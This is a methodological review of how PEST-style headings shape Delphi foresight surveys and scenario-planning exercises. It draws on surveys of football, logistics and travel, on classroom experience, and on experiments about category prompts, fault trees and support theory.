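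In a questionnaire of fixed length, the extra economic questions replace others. Fifteen projections divided equally among four headings would give each heading 3.75. After the split, economics has six and each of the others has three. If the team instead fixes the number per heading at three, the questionnaire grows from 12 projections to 15 without any cuts, but economics still has six of the 15. The survey took about 45 minutes, which the researchers considered the most they could ask, so they had little room to restore the balance by adding regulatory or social questions.

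A team can also split a heading without changing its weight. A questionnaire with 16 projections could have four each on regulation, society and technology, two on revenue and two on cost. Economics would still make up a quarter of the projections, and the two new headings would still remind people to consider both a club's revenue and its costs.

The 40 per cent may have been a reasoned choice. If the researchers would have written six economic projections even under a single economic heading, the split only recorded that decision. They say they split the heading to put more emphasis on the financial pressure clubs were under, which is a reason to favour economics. But they give no argument for 40 per cent in particular, or for treating regulation, society and technology as equally important. Beiderbeck does not report how many of the 78 ideas fell under each heading, which would have been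 one basis for setting the numbers.

When a team splits a heading because it divides easily, the resulting weighting is more likely to be accidental. Accountants already separate revenue from cost, but "social" has no ready-made division, and that doesn't make it less important. Asking experts to rank a draft list before fixing any quotas is a better guide to weighting. The football researchers asked the experts they had interviewed to rank their shortlist, and used the replies in choosing the final 15 projections. But every heading still ended with exactly three, so the ranking probably decided only which projections were chosen under each heading.

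The official 40 per cent also understates how much of the survey is about money. The salary cap is in the regulatory category, though it would limit the clubs' largest cost. The bankruptcy of lower-league clubs is in the social category. The eSports projection is in the technological category, but it is about when eSports will bring in at least 5 per cent of most clubs' revenue. Adding these three to the six economic projections makes nine out of 15, or 60 per cent. A quota for each category controls the survey's content only to the extent that the projections are sorted accurately.

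The experts' impact ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, are a rough check on the weights. The three revenue projections average 3.7, the regulatory ones 3.6, the social ones 3.3, the cost ones 3.2 and the technological ones 2.7. These averages support giving more space to revenue but not to cost, and they suggest that technology's one-fifth share is too large. But with only three projections per heading, a single projection can shift an average noticeably. Without the salary cap, the regulatory average would fall to about 3.25.

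### What 110 experts expected

The researchers invited 678 people, and 110 completed the survey in April and May 2020. Of these, 68 were from Germany and 98 were men. The largest group, 37 people, worked for clubs, and the rest came mainly from leagues and associations, universities, and businesses such as broadcasters and consultancies. The survey was a real-time Delphi with no separate rounds, so participants saw the group's answers as soon as they finished and could return to revise their own.

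The experts estimated the probability that each of seven projections would come true by the end of 2022. For the other eight, they chose the most likely date, from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2024, or answered "later than 2024" or "never".

| Heading | Projection | Mean probability, or most common answer | Impact (1–5) | Desirability (1–5) | Group in the final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
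| Regulatory | Clubs must guarantee administration in a disaster | Third quarter of 2021 (30%) | 3.1 | 3.4 | Opportunities |
| Regulatory | Fewer fixed dates in the international calendar | 24% | 3.4 | 3.0 | Ambiguous |
| Regulatory | Salary cap for players | Never (52%) | 4.2 | 3.2 | Ambiguous |
| Revenue | Investors hold more shares in clubs | 54% | 3.6 | 2.4 | Threats |
| Revenue | Broadcasting revenues start to fall | Never (30%) | 4.0 | 1.8 | Threats |
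| Revenue | Sponsorship revenues recover | Third quarter of 2022 (32%) | 3.6 | 3.5 | Opportunities |
| Cost | Player contracts depend more on performance | Never (24%) | 3.3 | 3.5 | Opportunities |
| Cost | Transfer fees recover | Third quarter of 2021 (19%) | 3.5 | 2.8 | Ambiguous |
| Cost | Clubs have fewer employees | 41% | 2.9 | 1.7 | Threats |
| Social | Stadium attendance is lower | 41% | 3.6 | 1.6 | Threats |
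| Social | One in ten lower-league clubs has gone bankrupt | 66% | 3.5 | 1.4 | Threats |
| Social | Clubs and players are much more aware of their social responsibility | 59% | 2.9 | 4.2 | Opportunities |
| Technological | eSports bring in at least 5% of revenue | After 2024 (38%) | 2.6 | 2.9 | Opportunities |
| Technological | Football widely uses remote training | 43% | 2.5 | 2.6 | Ambiguous |
| Technological | Fully personalised advertising is widespread | After 2024 (22%) | 3.0 | 3.4 | Opportunities |

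(Beiderbeck's results table gives the desirability of the disaster rules as 2.4, but the text and the breakdown by employer both point to about 3.4.)

The experts agreed on the likelihood or timing of only two projections, both regulatory. They thought a lighter match calendar was unlikely, and just over half expected that a salary cap would never be introduced, even though it had the highest impact rating.

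Elsewhere in the table, "never" can be the most common answer even when most experts expected the development, because those who expected it had to choose among 20 answers, while those who didn't had only one. For broadcasting revenues, 30 per cent chose "never", so about 70 per cent expected a fall at some point. Likewise, about three-quarters expected a change in player contracts.

The two answer formats also make the headings hard to compare. All three social projections have a percentage, but only one of the three regulatory projections does, so averaging the probabilities by heading would compare different kinds of answer. Beiderbeck and colleagues now advise against mixing formats because they had to reduce both to three broad categories to analyse them together, which lost detail.

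### Scenarios that cut across the headings

To build scenarios, the researchers used an algorithm that groups projections with similar ratings for probability, impact and desirability. The last column of the table shows the three resulting groups, none of which matches a heading. The cost projections are spread over all three groups, and each of the other headings is split between two. The opportunities include at least one projection from every heading.

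This is weaker evidence against the headings than it may seem. Sorting the 15 projections at random into groups of the same sizes would split every heading about 69 per cent of the time. As Beiderbeck notes, the groups also mostly reflect what the experts wanted. Every threat has a desirability of 2.4 or lower and every opportunity 2.9 or higher. The developments people dislike need not all be economic or all social, so grouping by desirability will usually cross the headings, and it doesn't show which developments cause one another.

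The researchers looked for causes separately, by coding the experts' comments for links between projections. Only two projections stood out. New disaster rules would encourage other changes, including more flexible player contracts, which links a regulatory projection to a cost projection. The researchers treated the other 13 as largely independent, as they had intended when writing them. Yet their description of the threats includes a causal chain in which local businesses stop sponsoring small clubs, some of those clubs go bankrupt or need rescuing, and investors buy in. The chain runs from revenue to a social projection and back to revenue.

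Beiderbeck also infers, from the absence of regulatory and technological projections among the threats, that the experts saw Covid-19 mainly as an economic and social danger. But the experts had little chance to say otherwise, because the regulatory projections are all reforms that somebody might propose as a remedy, and the technological ones describe new tools or sources of income. If the questionnaire had included a projection that governments would still be limiting crowds in 2022, a regulatory item might well have appeared among the threats.

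### The case for a framework, and for changing it

Beiderbeck and colleagues strongly recommend that Delphi researchers use a framework. They say theirs helped them structure their thinking and involve experts from different areas, and that a framework makes the set of projections more complete. They also needed it to organize their reading, because there was almost no research on Covid-19 and football and they had to search newspapers and trade magazines instead.

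These recommendations come from one team's experience with one survey. Like the logistics survey, it had no version without headings for comparison. The benefit for recruiting is the easiest to believe, since a team that needs three people for each area will notice if it has ten finance directors and no technology experts. The claim about completeness is more doubtful. Beiderbeck's literature review mentions research on threats to elite women's football in England and on the position of referees, but neither subject appears in the 15 projections. Both could have gone under an existing heading, but each heading already had three projections.

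The same researchers warn against following existing frameworks "blindly", and they adapted PEST for their own survey. They rewrote the political heading because it fitted football badly, and divided the economic heading after practitioners told them where the pressure was. They accept that some subjects don't suit this kind of framework, and suggest starting from an established theory instead.

Beiderbeck later dropped PEST altogether. For a survey with FIFA, football's world governing body, he and three colleagues asked 85 technical directors of national associations how technology would change the game by 2026. All the projections would have fallen under PEST's technological category. The researchers instead grouped them by who would be affected, with three for players, four for coaches and three for technical directors. The number in each group depended on the content. Coaches had four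 because there was one projection for each of three kinds of technology (communication, data and equipment) and another on the digital skills of coaching staff.

### A travel survey with the headings added afterwards

A survey built without PEST would make a useful comparison, but a description of where the projections came from is not enough to identify one. Levis, Fontana and Ughetto (2021), in *A look into the future of blockchain technology*, took theirs from literature, 12 interviews and conferences. They nevertheless arranged the 20 projections under socio-cultural, policy, economic, technological and business headings, borrowed from the logistics survey. (Their text mentions six categories, but the list has five.)

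*Door-to-door travel in 2035* (Kluge, Ringbeck and Spinler, 2020) is a better comparison. It reports a survey of 38 experts on how people will make long-haul journeys, including the trips to and from the airport. The researchers interviewed 18 people, reviewed the literature and drafted 51 projections, which they cut to 17 after a workshop and tests. They describe STEEP as "an additional grouping". Of the 17 projections, six were social, five technological, four economic, one environmental and one political. Equal quotas would have given each category three or four.

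Kluge and colleagues take the many social and technological projections as a sign that these areas may drive future travel. The count reflects which topics came up in the interviews and the literature, which is some evidence, but it also depends on how the projections were sorted. All six social projections concern what passengers will want or need, and a more comfortable seat could equally count as a product airlines sell.

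Working without quotas also had a drawback, because a heading with only one projection could easily drop out of the scenarios. The researchers built their three scenarios only from the seven projections, out of 17, on which the experts agreed. That excluded the only political projection and the only environmental one, that passengers will pay more for eco-friendly journeys, although the experts rated the environmental projection the second most desirable of all. If every projection had the same 41 per cent chance of reaching agreement, independently of the others, a heading with one projection would be represented in the scenarios 41 per cent of the time and a heading with three about 80 per cent. A minimum number of projections per heading can protect a subject from disappearing in this way, without requiring equal numbers.

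Some scenarios here also combine projections from different headings. One joins three social projections with a technological one, and another joins a social projection with an economic one. The last contains a single projection, about technology companies taking over services on board. As in the football survey, an algorithm grouped the projections by the experts' ratings, so the mix of headings is little evidence of whether the researchers started with headings or added them later.

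Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020) look back on their travel survey in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* and wish they had used an underlying theory as well as the literature. They mean an account of how something works, such as how environmental innovations spread, rather than just a list of headings. They also conclude from the pandemic, which cut demand for European airlines by more than 80 per cent between September 2019 and September 2020, that some uncertainties are beyond the Delphi technique. But they had told the experts in their questionnaire to assume no medical crises.

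## What scenario teachers found when students used PEST

In *Scenario planning* (2004), Frances O'Brien of Warwick Business School reviewed 15 years of a course in which over 1,000 participants had learned to build scenarios, many of them for real organisations. As a teacher, she could see how the headings worked with each new class, whereas researchers who run a Delphi survey usually see theirs used only once. Her students began by listing factors, meaning any drivers or events that might shape an organisation's future. They then picked out the uncertain ones and built their scenarios around them.

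### Fifteen years of exchange rates

*Teaching scenario planning* (Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, 2009) sets out and reappraises five common pitfalls that O'Brien found. In the first, students who used PEST kept returning to exchange rates, interest rates and the level of economic activity in the UK, and then gave these factors a prominent place in their scenarios.

This is odd, because three of PEST's four headings aren't economic. The problem probably arose after the listing, when students decided which uncertainties mattered most. A heading can prompt a group to list an ageing population or a new technology, but it doesn't influence that decision. Business students know how interest rates affect a company, and rates can obviously rise or fall. A quota for each category would have balanced their lists without changing which uncertainties they chose.

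The choice was understandable, given that British interest rates stood at 15 per cent in late 1989 and sterling was forced out of the European exchange rate mechanism in 1992. But if every group picks the same three factors, their scenarios will contain little that is specific to the organisation they are for.

The other four pitfalls have less to do with headings, since students can fall into them with PEST, STEEPLE or no framework at all. Many students wrote one optimistic scenario and one pessimistic one. They dwelt on whatever was in the news, such as terrorism, a habit O'Brien called "future myopia". They also built in assumptions from their own lives, for instance that peace would last, and presented the results dully.

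### What O'Brien changed

O'Brien accepted that a teacher can't control students' views of the world and can only acknowledge them as a starting point, so she changed the exercise. Each student now brainstormed alone before the group met to sort the results into clusters. The target was at least 40 uncertain factors and a smaller number of predetermined ones, whose outcome is already settled. For example, the people who will turn eighteen in 2040 have already been born, so the fall in the number of eighteen-year-olds, one of the university team's factors, is mostly predetermined. She encouraged students to consider categories beyond PEST, such as competition and regulation. At the end, they checked how well each of the organisation's strategic options would work in every scenario.

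She also replaced lectures with facilitated workshops and had students use the internet for research. The lecturers told students early on that they expected creative work. To challenge students' assumptions about how advanced society is, the lecturers asked who knew somebody who could not read or write. Students were to present their scenarios as news broadcasts or newspaper headlines rather than tables, and could write them in the past, present or future tense.

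O'Brien reports that unchallenging themes became less frequent and that the new brainstorming step produced a richer and more varied set of factors. The target of 40 factors may explain much of this improvement, since exchange rates, interest rates and the British economy fill only three places. The extra categories probably did less to help students think about the wider world, because competition and regulation both draw attention back towards the organisation. Competition belongs to the industry environment, and regulation overlaps with "political", as it did in the football survey.

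Wright and colleagues object to the target because it makes students decide too early which factors are uncertain. They prefer to let the group decide later, by comparing factors with one another. This is a fair objection to labelling factors early, but not to asking for many of them.

### Four objections to the headings

The broader case against PEST comes from a group of scenario teachers and consultants associated with the University of Strathclyde. In *The role of scenario planning in exploring the environment*, Burt, Wright and colleagues (2006) reviewed the classic studies of the business environment and the leading American and European strategy textbooks. They found the recommended approaches inadequate and proposed scenario planning instead, illustrating it with one case. Wright and Cairns worked on both this paper and the 2009 one, so the two count as one school's opinion. Their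 argument has four independent premises.

PEST's headings are generic, since a hospital and a shipping company get the same four words. Wright and colleagues prefer to see each organisation's environment as specific to it. But generic headings don't have to produce generic factors. One student list they print includes both "monetary policies", which could appear on any list, and the effect of the African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American trade law. The two items differ in how precisely they were written. Wright and colleagues recommend settling the question first, for example whether a particular organisation can survive, and judging every factor by its bearing on that question. A team can do this and keep PEST. Headings made to fit the organisation also carry a risk, because they will tend to reflect what its managers already watch. The managers Aguilar studied watched their markets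 and neglected nearly everything else.

In Wright and colleagues' experience, a PEST brainstorm seldom yields new insights, because people list familiar things in general terms. Any brainstorm has this limit, though. Ron Bradfield, one of PEST's critics and a co-author of the 2006 paper, filmed three groups of Strathclyde MBA students for the thesis *Scenario success criteria* (2012). His summary of their instructions mentions brainstorming and clustering driving forces, but no PEST headings. These students also produced a narrow range of ideas, mostly from recent news: the rise of China, British politics, the European economy and technology. They did little of the research they were asked to do between sessions, and some of what they found came from the same newspapers.

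Somebody raised the less obvious ideas of famine, disease, religion and conflict, but the groups ignored them or gave them minor attention. Using a "social" heading as a prompt would have added nothing, since people had already suggested these ideas. Requiring the groups to carry some social factors into the next stage might have kept these ideas under consideration.

The strongest objection to PEST is that its headings hide links between factors. A list under headings has no place to record that one item causes another, even when both are under the same heading. But this is a problem only if the analysis stops at the list. Wright and colleagues begin their own exercise with a PEST brainstorm and draw the links afterwards, so they evidently don't think the headings make the links impossible to find.

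**The headings do not explain how change unfolds.** They only sort factors. Listing "trade barriers" under "economic" does not show whether barriers will rise, what would cause that or what would follow. A team that stops at the list has no account of change, and here too the remedy is further work. A Delphi survey can have the same gap, whatever method produced its projections, because a projection usually leaves out how the world got there.

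The generic results therefore come from the headings, but this is easy to correct. Familiar ideas are a problem with brainstorming in general, and the missing links and dynamics come from treating the list as the finished analysis. Wright and colleagues also describe how teams tend to treat whatever they find while filling in PEST as established knowledge, even if it comes from a single website with an interest in the matter. A column for the source beside each factor would at least make this visible.

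### From 81 factors to eight clusters

Wright and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a class exercise on health and education in Sub-Saharan Africa. Many of the MBA students, particularly the most able, first asked what the subject had to do with business. Their teachers had chosen it partly because it was unfamiliar, so that students would have to do research and question their sources.

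One group of six students listed 81 factors under STEEP. (The printed examples also include a sixth heading, "legal".) The list has the usual sorting problems. Governments' commitment to ending food shortages is under "technological". Tiered drug pricing is under "social", while preferential prices for antiviral drugs, nearly the same thing, are under "technological".

The students then put all 81 factors on a wall and moved them around for about an hour until they had eight groups. There was only one rule. Arrows had to connect every factor in a group to every other, directly or through other factors, and each arrow had to mean that one thing affects another or comes before it. A group of this kind is a causal cluster. Two of the eight show how far the factors travelled from their original headings:

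| Heading on the list | "Access to skills and knowledge" | "Demographic pressures" |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Educated people stay or leave; knowledge is reused locally; mindset for success or failure; education leads to jobs | Young population; cultural differences |
| Technological | Affordable wireless; cheaper hardware; computer and communication networks | None |
| Economic | None | Migration |
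| Political | Access to secondary and higher education | Religious organisations |
| Legal | Software licences; access to intellectual property | Refugee status |

The skills cluster lets the group follow a chain of effects that was scattered across the list. For instance, cheaper hardware could make networks affordable, networks could widen access to education, and education could lead to jobs that keep graduates from emigrating. Clusters also make repetition easier to see. The German logistics survey had four projections on documents split between two headings, and they would probably have ended up side by side on a wall.

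The clusters cross the PEST headings, which is unsurprising in itself. Wright and colleagues print 43 of the 81 factors. These form 903 pairs, and only 140 of them lie within a single heading. If every pair were equally likely to be linked, about 85 per cent of the links would run between headings.

The arrows should also be read with some caution. Connecting 81 factors in eight clusters takes at least 81 − 8 = 73 arrows. If the students drew them within the hour, they had less than a minute for each, on a subject that was new to most of them. Under the rule, an arrow can also mean only that one factor comes before another. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows record the group's views, not objective truth, and they cite a warning by the researcher Franz Liebl that highly political problems may not break down into causes and effects at all.

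Grouping factors into clusters can also separate related ones. For example, "educated people stay or leave" is in the skills cluster and "migration" is in the demographic one, although the first is part of the second. The arrows show links within clusters but not between them. Cross-impact analysis is one way to examine the 28 possible pairs of clusters.

### The chart of impact and predictability

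Next, the students named each cluster and placed it on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how strongly the cluster would affect the issue of concern, which was the future of a named organisation involved in health education. The vertical axis shows how predictable the outcome is. An election that is certain to take place can still be highly unpredictable because its result is unknown.

The scenarios come from the corner of high impact and low predictability. A cluster with little impact isn't worth a scenario, and a predictable one will be much the same in all of them. From this corner the students chose the two most important clusters, local and regional governance and global factors outside the region, and described two plausible outcomes for each:

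- Governance is either corrupt, unstable and dependent on others, or effective, stable and peaceful.
- The outside world either offers debt relief, fair trade and help, or turns protectionist, loses interest and slides into unrest and a slowdown.

Two outcomes for each of two clusters made four combinations, and each became a scenario. The students had to check that all four were possible. If bad governance could never occur with a helpful outside world, for example, the two clusters would not be independent, and the group would have to replace one of them. At the end, the students worked the outcomes of factors from the other clusters into the four stories.

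Wright and colleagues believe that this procedure avoids two of O'Brien's pitfalls, obvious factors and simple good-and-bad scenarios, but it is less clear that their own example avoids either. Several of the eight cluster names look like the old headings reworded. "Local and regional governance" is close to "political", "inter-regional economic relationships" to "economic", and "management of ecology and environment" to "environmental". The clusters' contents are more mixed than their names, but the students put the names on the chart.

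Each of the four outcomes is almost entirely good or almost entirely bad, so combining them gives one scenario in which everything goes well and another in which everything goes badly. The students called the bad one "Open Wound", and Wright and colleagues describe it as largely pessimistic, though it begins with some hopeful events. The method adds the two mixed scenarios in between. In one of these, "Self Help", the region governs itself well while the rest of the world ignores it. Students who write only a best and a worst case would probably miss this future, and an aid organisation would need a different plan for it.

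The chart also hides differences in predictability within a cluster. The skills cluster has a single position, though it contains both the falling price of hardware, which was fairly predictable, and educated people's decisions to stay or leave, which were not. A Delphi survey avoids this by asking about each projection separately. It also records how far the experts disagreed, whereas the chart shows only the position the group settled on. A team with time for both could draw the clusters first and use them to choose projections. In the logistics survey, this might have joined trade barriers to global sourcing.

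### Specialists and outsiders

Wright and colleagues concede that the PEST headings may force a technologist to consider the economy or an economist to consider technology, since people tend to think within their own sphere. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that PEST only brings out what people already know, unless the complaint is about what the group knows, rather than what each member would think to mention. Someone in the group may know that a new visa law is coming, while the engineer filling in the list would never have mentioned it. A heading can prompt the group to ask for what one member knows, though it can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

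If so, PEST should help a mixed team more than a uniform one. O'Brien's experience is consistent with that, since many business students can talk about interest rates but few know much about religion or epidemics. But she did not compare mixed and uniform groups.

To fill gaps in a group's knowledge, the critics invite outsiders, whom they call "remarkable people". These need not be leading experts, because experts can be so absorbed in current practice that they expect it to continue. For a project on cheap flights in Europe, Wright and colleagues would consider people who know about high-speed rail, the government of the European Union or terrorism. An outsider might persuade the group that a question it thought settled is still open, or the reverse. For a project on online government services in Britain, which involved local councils, police and education authorities among others, they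 brought in technologists and people who think critically about the role of governance in society. They also looked at what Singapore, Australia and the United States were doing.

Bringing in outsiders costs money, although students were good at finding them through friends and relatives and by calling strangers. The outsiders' influence also depends on who invites them, since a team can choose people who will surprise it only in ways it likes. The German logistics panel had no outsiders, so nobody from customs could question its views on trade.

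Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, describe a later procedure by Philip Meissner and others. Members of an organisation and informed outsiders use PESTEL to name factors, then rate each factor's impact and uncertainty. A factor that insiders rate significantly lower than outsiders on both scales counts as a blind spot for the organisation. Usefully, the procedure produces figures that others can check. The outsiders may be the ones who are wrong, so a gap in the ratings is a reason to look at a factor again and doesn't settle how much it matters.

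### Long experience without a control group

O'Brien's evidence is strongest on what students commonly do. She had read scenarios from 15 years of classes, enough to recognise a habit, and the economic factors she names are specific enough for other teachers to look for. Her evidence on causes is weaker. Her later thesis, *The development and use of tools to support the strategy process* (2013), describes the work as action research, in which a researcher applies a method, reflects on the result and revises the method. No class worked without PEST for comparison. The remedies were also introduced together, in years when the internet made research much easier, so nobody can tell whether the target of 40 factors, the workshops or the extra categories caused any improvement.

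Wright and colleagues also draw on long practice, but their case for clustering rests on their own judgment and on examples they selected. In the African exercise, six students got from a list to four scenarios, but this doesn't show that the scenarios were better than those the same students would have written straight from the list. Wright and colleagues teach the method and use it in their consulting work, so they know it in detail but also have a reason to favor it.

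Scenario teachers have reported failures as well as successes. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a scenario project that worked with one that did not. In the failed case, nine senior managers knew that their strategy was in trouble but put off the decision, passed responsibility to the board and talked up the existing business. The paper attributes the failure to these ways of coping with stress and suggests interviewing managers beforehand to see whether they are ready. This may well be right, but if successes are credited to the method and failures are blamed on the client, no one can judge from the results of such projects whether the method works.

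Bradfield judges the whole field more harshly, arguing that its many models rest largely on anecdote and make the work look easier than it is. He recommends an experienced facilitator throughout and warns that groups in a hurry mostly recombine what they already knew. In their 2019 review, Wright, Cairns, Goodwin and O'Brien concede that the basic scenario method may reinforce people's current views, a fault they had blamed on PEST. They also note that scenario planners still generally list driving forces under PESTEL or something like it.

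A large class could supply much of the missing evidence in an afternoon. Half the groups would list factors with PEST and half without. Within each half, some groups would then build causal clusters before writing scenarios, and others would write scenarios straight from the list. Judges who did not know which method each group had used would count the different subjects on each list and the links between subjects in each scenario. If PEST narrows people's thinking, the PEST lists should cover fewer subjects, whether or not the groups go on to cluster. If the harm comes from going straight from the list to the scenario, groups that used PEST and then clustered should do as well as those that clustered without it. Controlled tests of category prompts provide evidence on the first possibility, but little on what happens once a group starts linking factors by cause.

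## Experiments on how headings change ideas and probabilities

The most careful tests of category prompts come from research on personal decisions and did not use PEST headings. They still show how headings change the lists people write, because the rest of the task stayed the same. O'Brien's classes and the Delphi surveys could not show this.

### Objectives that people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they had yet to choose a business school. The students wrote down their objectives, meaning anything they wanted from the choice, such as a good location. They then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. The ticked objectives that a student had not written down were ones the student cared about but had not thought of.

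The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives. Their own lists had covered 6.0 of these and missed 7.6. Some of the 7.6 may only have sounded sensible, since ticking a box is easy. But the students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and their own lists had missed an average of four of these. One student in ten had missed their most important objective. Students missed important objectives less often than minor ones. On average, they missed 1.4 of their top five, compared with the 2.8 or so expected if importance had made no difference.

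Two further studies and a project with twelve executives at a technology company gave similar results. The problem is harder for a team writing projections, because the team may miss a development that none of its members has heard of. The students were listing their own wishes, so they already knew the things they left out.

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) investigated why people miss objectives. They had 94 students list what they wanted from a poster for their room, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so much. Of the 78 usable answers, 49 per cent described thinking that was too narrow, such as fixing on a few aspects, and 36 per cent described too little thought. Headings should help with narrow thinking because they point to neglected areas, but someone who stopped early may need only encouragement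 to continue.

Bond and colleagues also looked for narrowness in the 2008 data. They sorted the master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had remembered in each. In the first study, students remembered 2.60 objectives in their top category and 0.58 in their bottom one. The researchers calculated that random remembering would have given 1.84 and 1.36.

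This comparison exaggerates how narrowly the students thought, because ranking categories by the number of objectives remembered produces a gap even when the differences are due to chance. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, three or four in each category, and remembers each with a probability of 44 per cent, whatever its category. The fullest category will then contain about 2.5 remembered objectives on average and the emptiest about 0.6, almost exactly what the students produced. The main remaining evidence that they thought too narrowly is their own explanations, and people often misjudge why they forgot something.

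### Category names, examples and a second attempt

Memory research gives a reason to expect headings to help. Bond and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone, in which people recalled more items when they had the names of the items' categories. Memory research also gives a reason for caution about examples, because seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

In their first test of headings, only twenty doctoral students took part, listing an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, including "personal objectives after graduating" and "other", and added an average of 4.5 more. The additions covered 2.9 relevant objectives on the master list that the first attempt had missed. Students who added objectives rated them nearly as important as their earlier ones (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9). But no group got a second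 chance to think without the headings, so the test can't separate the effect of the headings from the effect of a second attempt.

The next experiment removed the second chance. MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school in a single attempt, with no help, with five category names, or with four examples. The results for the 158 who completed it correctly were:

| Help given | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives missed |
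|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five category names | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 | 10.8 |

(The figure of 10.5 leaves out the share of the four examples that students would probably not have listed without help.)

The category names lengthened the lists by more than a third, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations if the three groups were the same size. Yet students given the names missed just as many relevant objectives as those who had no help. They seem to have divided the same concerns more finely, writing two or three specific entries where others wrote one general one. A team that counts the items under its PEST headings could mistake this for better coverage. In the university example, the six technological projections about teaching software would add six items to the count but cover one subject.

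Students who saw the examples missed 2.9 more relevant objectives than those who had no help, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm. PEST worksheets often print examples under each heading, such as taxation or energy costs, and a group that reads these first may list more things of the same kind. The experiment gives a reason to start with bare headings, though the students were listing objectives rather than factors in the outside world.

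The largest experiment separated the effect of headings from the effect of encouragement. First, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing an internship, 6.4 on average. Each student then received one of six requests to extend the list. The plainest only asked them to review it. The other five first warned them that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at the first attempt and can find more with a little thought.

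| Request | Average number of objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, and four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the biggest difference, about 1.1 standard deviations compared with the plain review. Adding category names to the warning brought another 0.8 objectives, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. With groups of about 50, a real effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, so headings may still help people who are already trying. The experiment does show that a demanding number works well, which fits the suspicion that O'Brien's target of 40 factors improved her students'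 lists more than her extra categories did.

The objectives the students added were, on average, as important to them as the ones they started with. But the table gives the number of entries, and as the previous experiment showed, a longer list is not necessarily more complete.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list as many ideas as they can, alone and without headings, then use categories to extend the list, aiming to double its length. They advise groups to pool their lists only afterwards, since hearing others' ideas can draw members away from their own. The logistics researchers followed the first part of this advice by adding PEST after their brainstorming, but they used the headings only to sort ideas.

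The categories in these experiments fitted the decision closely. A prospective student can get a much clearer idea of what to look for from "professional costs" than a university thinking about 2040 can get from "economic". PEST could therefore be a weaker prompt, but it could also be a stronger one, because it draws attention to conditions outside the organisation that managers tend to neglect, while the students already cared about everything on their lists.

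### A car that fails to start

Headings can also change the probabilities people give. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They gave the details in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

College students estimated how many of every 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start, delaying its driver by at least a minute, came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. A third group saw these three but not the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone's instructions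 included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 of the 100 delays to "all other problems" and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have attributed 46.8 delays to "all other problems", because the 39 now belonged there. They attributed only about 16, double the full-tree figure, and assigned the other 84 or so to the three remaining branches, which should have received about 53.

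Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. They certainly knew that cars have ignition systems, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they overlooked the missing branches. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was more likely to start. If this carries over to foresight, a questionnaire that omits disease could make the future seem safer to readers, as well as drawing their attention to other dangers.

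Fischhoff and colleagues also found that describing the branches in more detail had only small effects. But when they split one branch into two, people gave the two parts more total importance than the single branch had received. Adding an explanatory note under "technological" would therefore probably change the answers less than replacing the heading with "digital technology" and "other technology".

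Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low "all other" figure. The first was availability, which means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch prompts none. The second was ambiguity. If the tree has no starting branch, a person who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it as a battery problem instead of adding it to "all other". The third was credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, leaving little for "all other".

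To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and had people list causes and sort them into categories as separate tasks. Availability was a general threat to such estimates, and ambiguity made the problem worse where the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

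PEST headings are likely to be more ambiguous than the systems of a car. A mechanic can say where the ignition system ends, but a carbon tax fits under two PEST headings and five STEEPLE headings. If a questionnaire has no legal heading, some respondents will think of a court ruling and put it under political, while others will not think of it at all. The final figures do not show which happened. Printing a sorting rule beside the headings would reduce the ambiguity, but it would not remind respondents of items that have no heading.

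### Support theory and equal shares

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put the influence of descriptions into a formula in 1994. In their support theory, people judge descriptions of events more than the events themselves. Each description A has an amount of support, s(A), which depends on the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

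If A is a broad description, and A₁ and A₂ name its parts, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose "a technological disruption" has a support of 2 and "any other disruption" has 3. The judged probability of a technological disruption is then 2/5, or 40 per cent. If it is split into "a cyberattack" and "any other technological disruption", more examples may come to mind, so that each part has a support of 1.5. Together the parts have 3 out of 6, so the judged probability rises to 50 per cent even though nothing about the world has changed.

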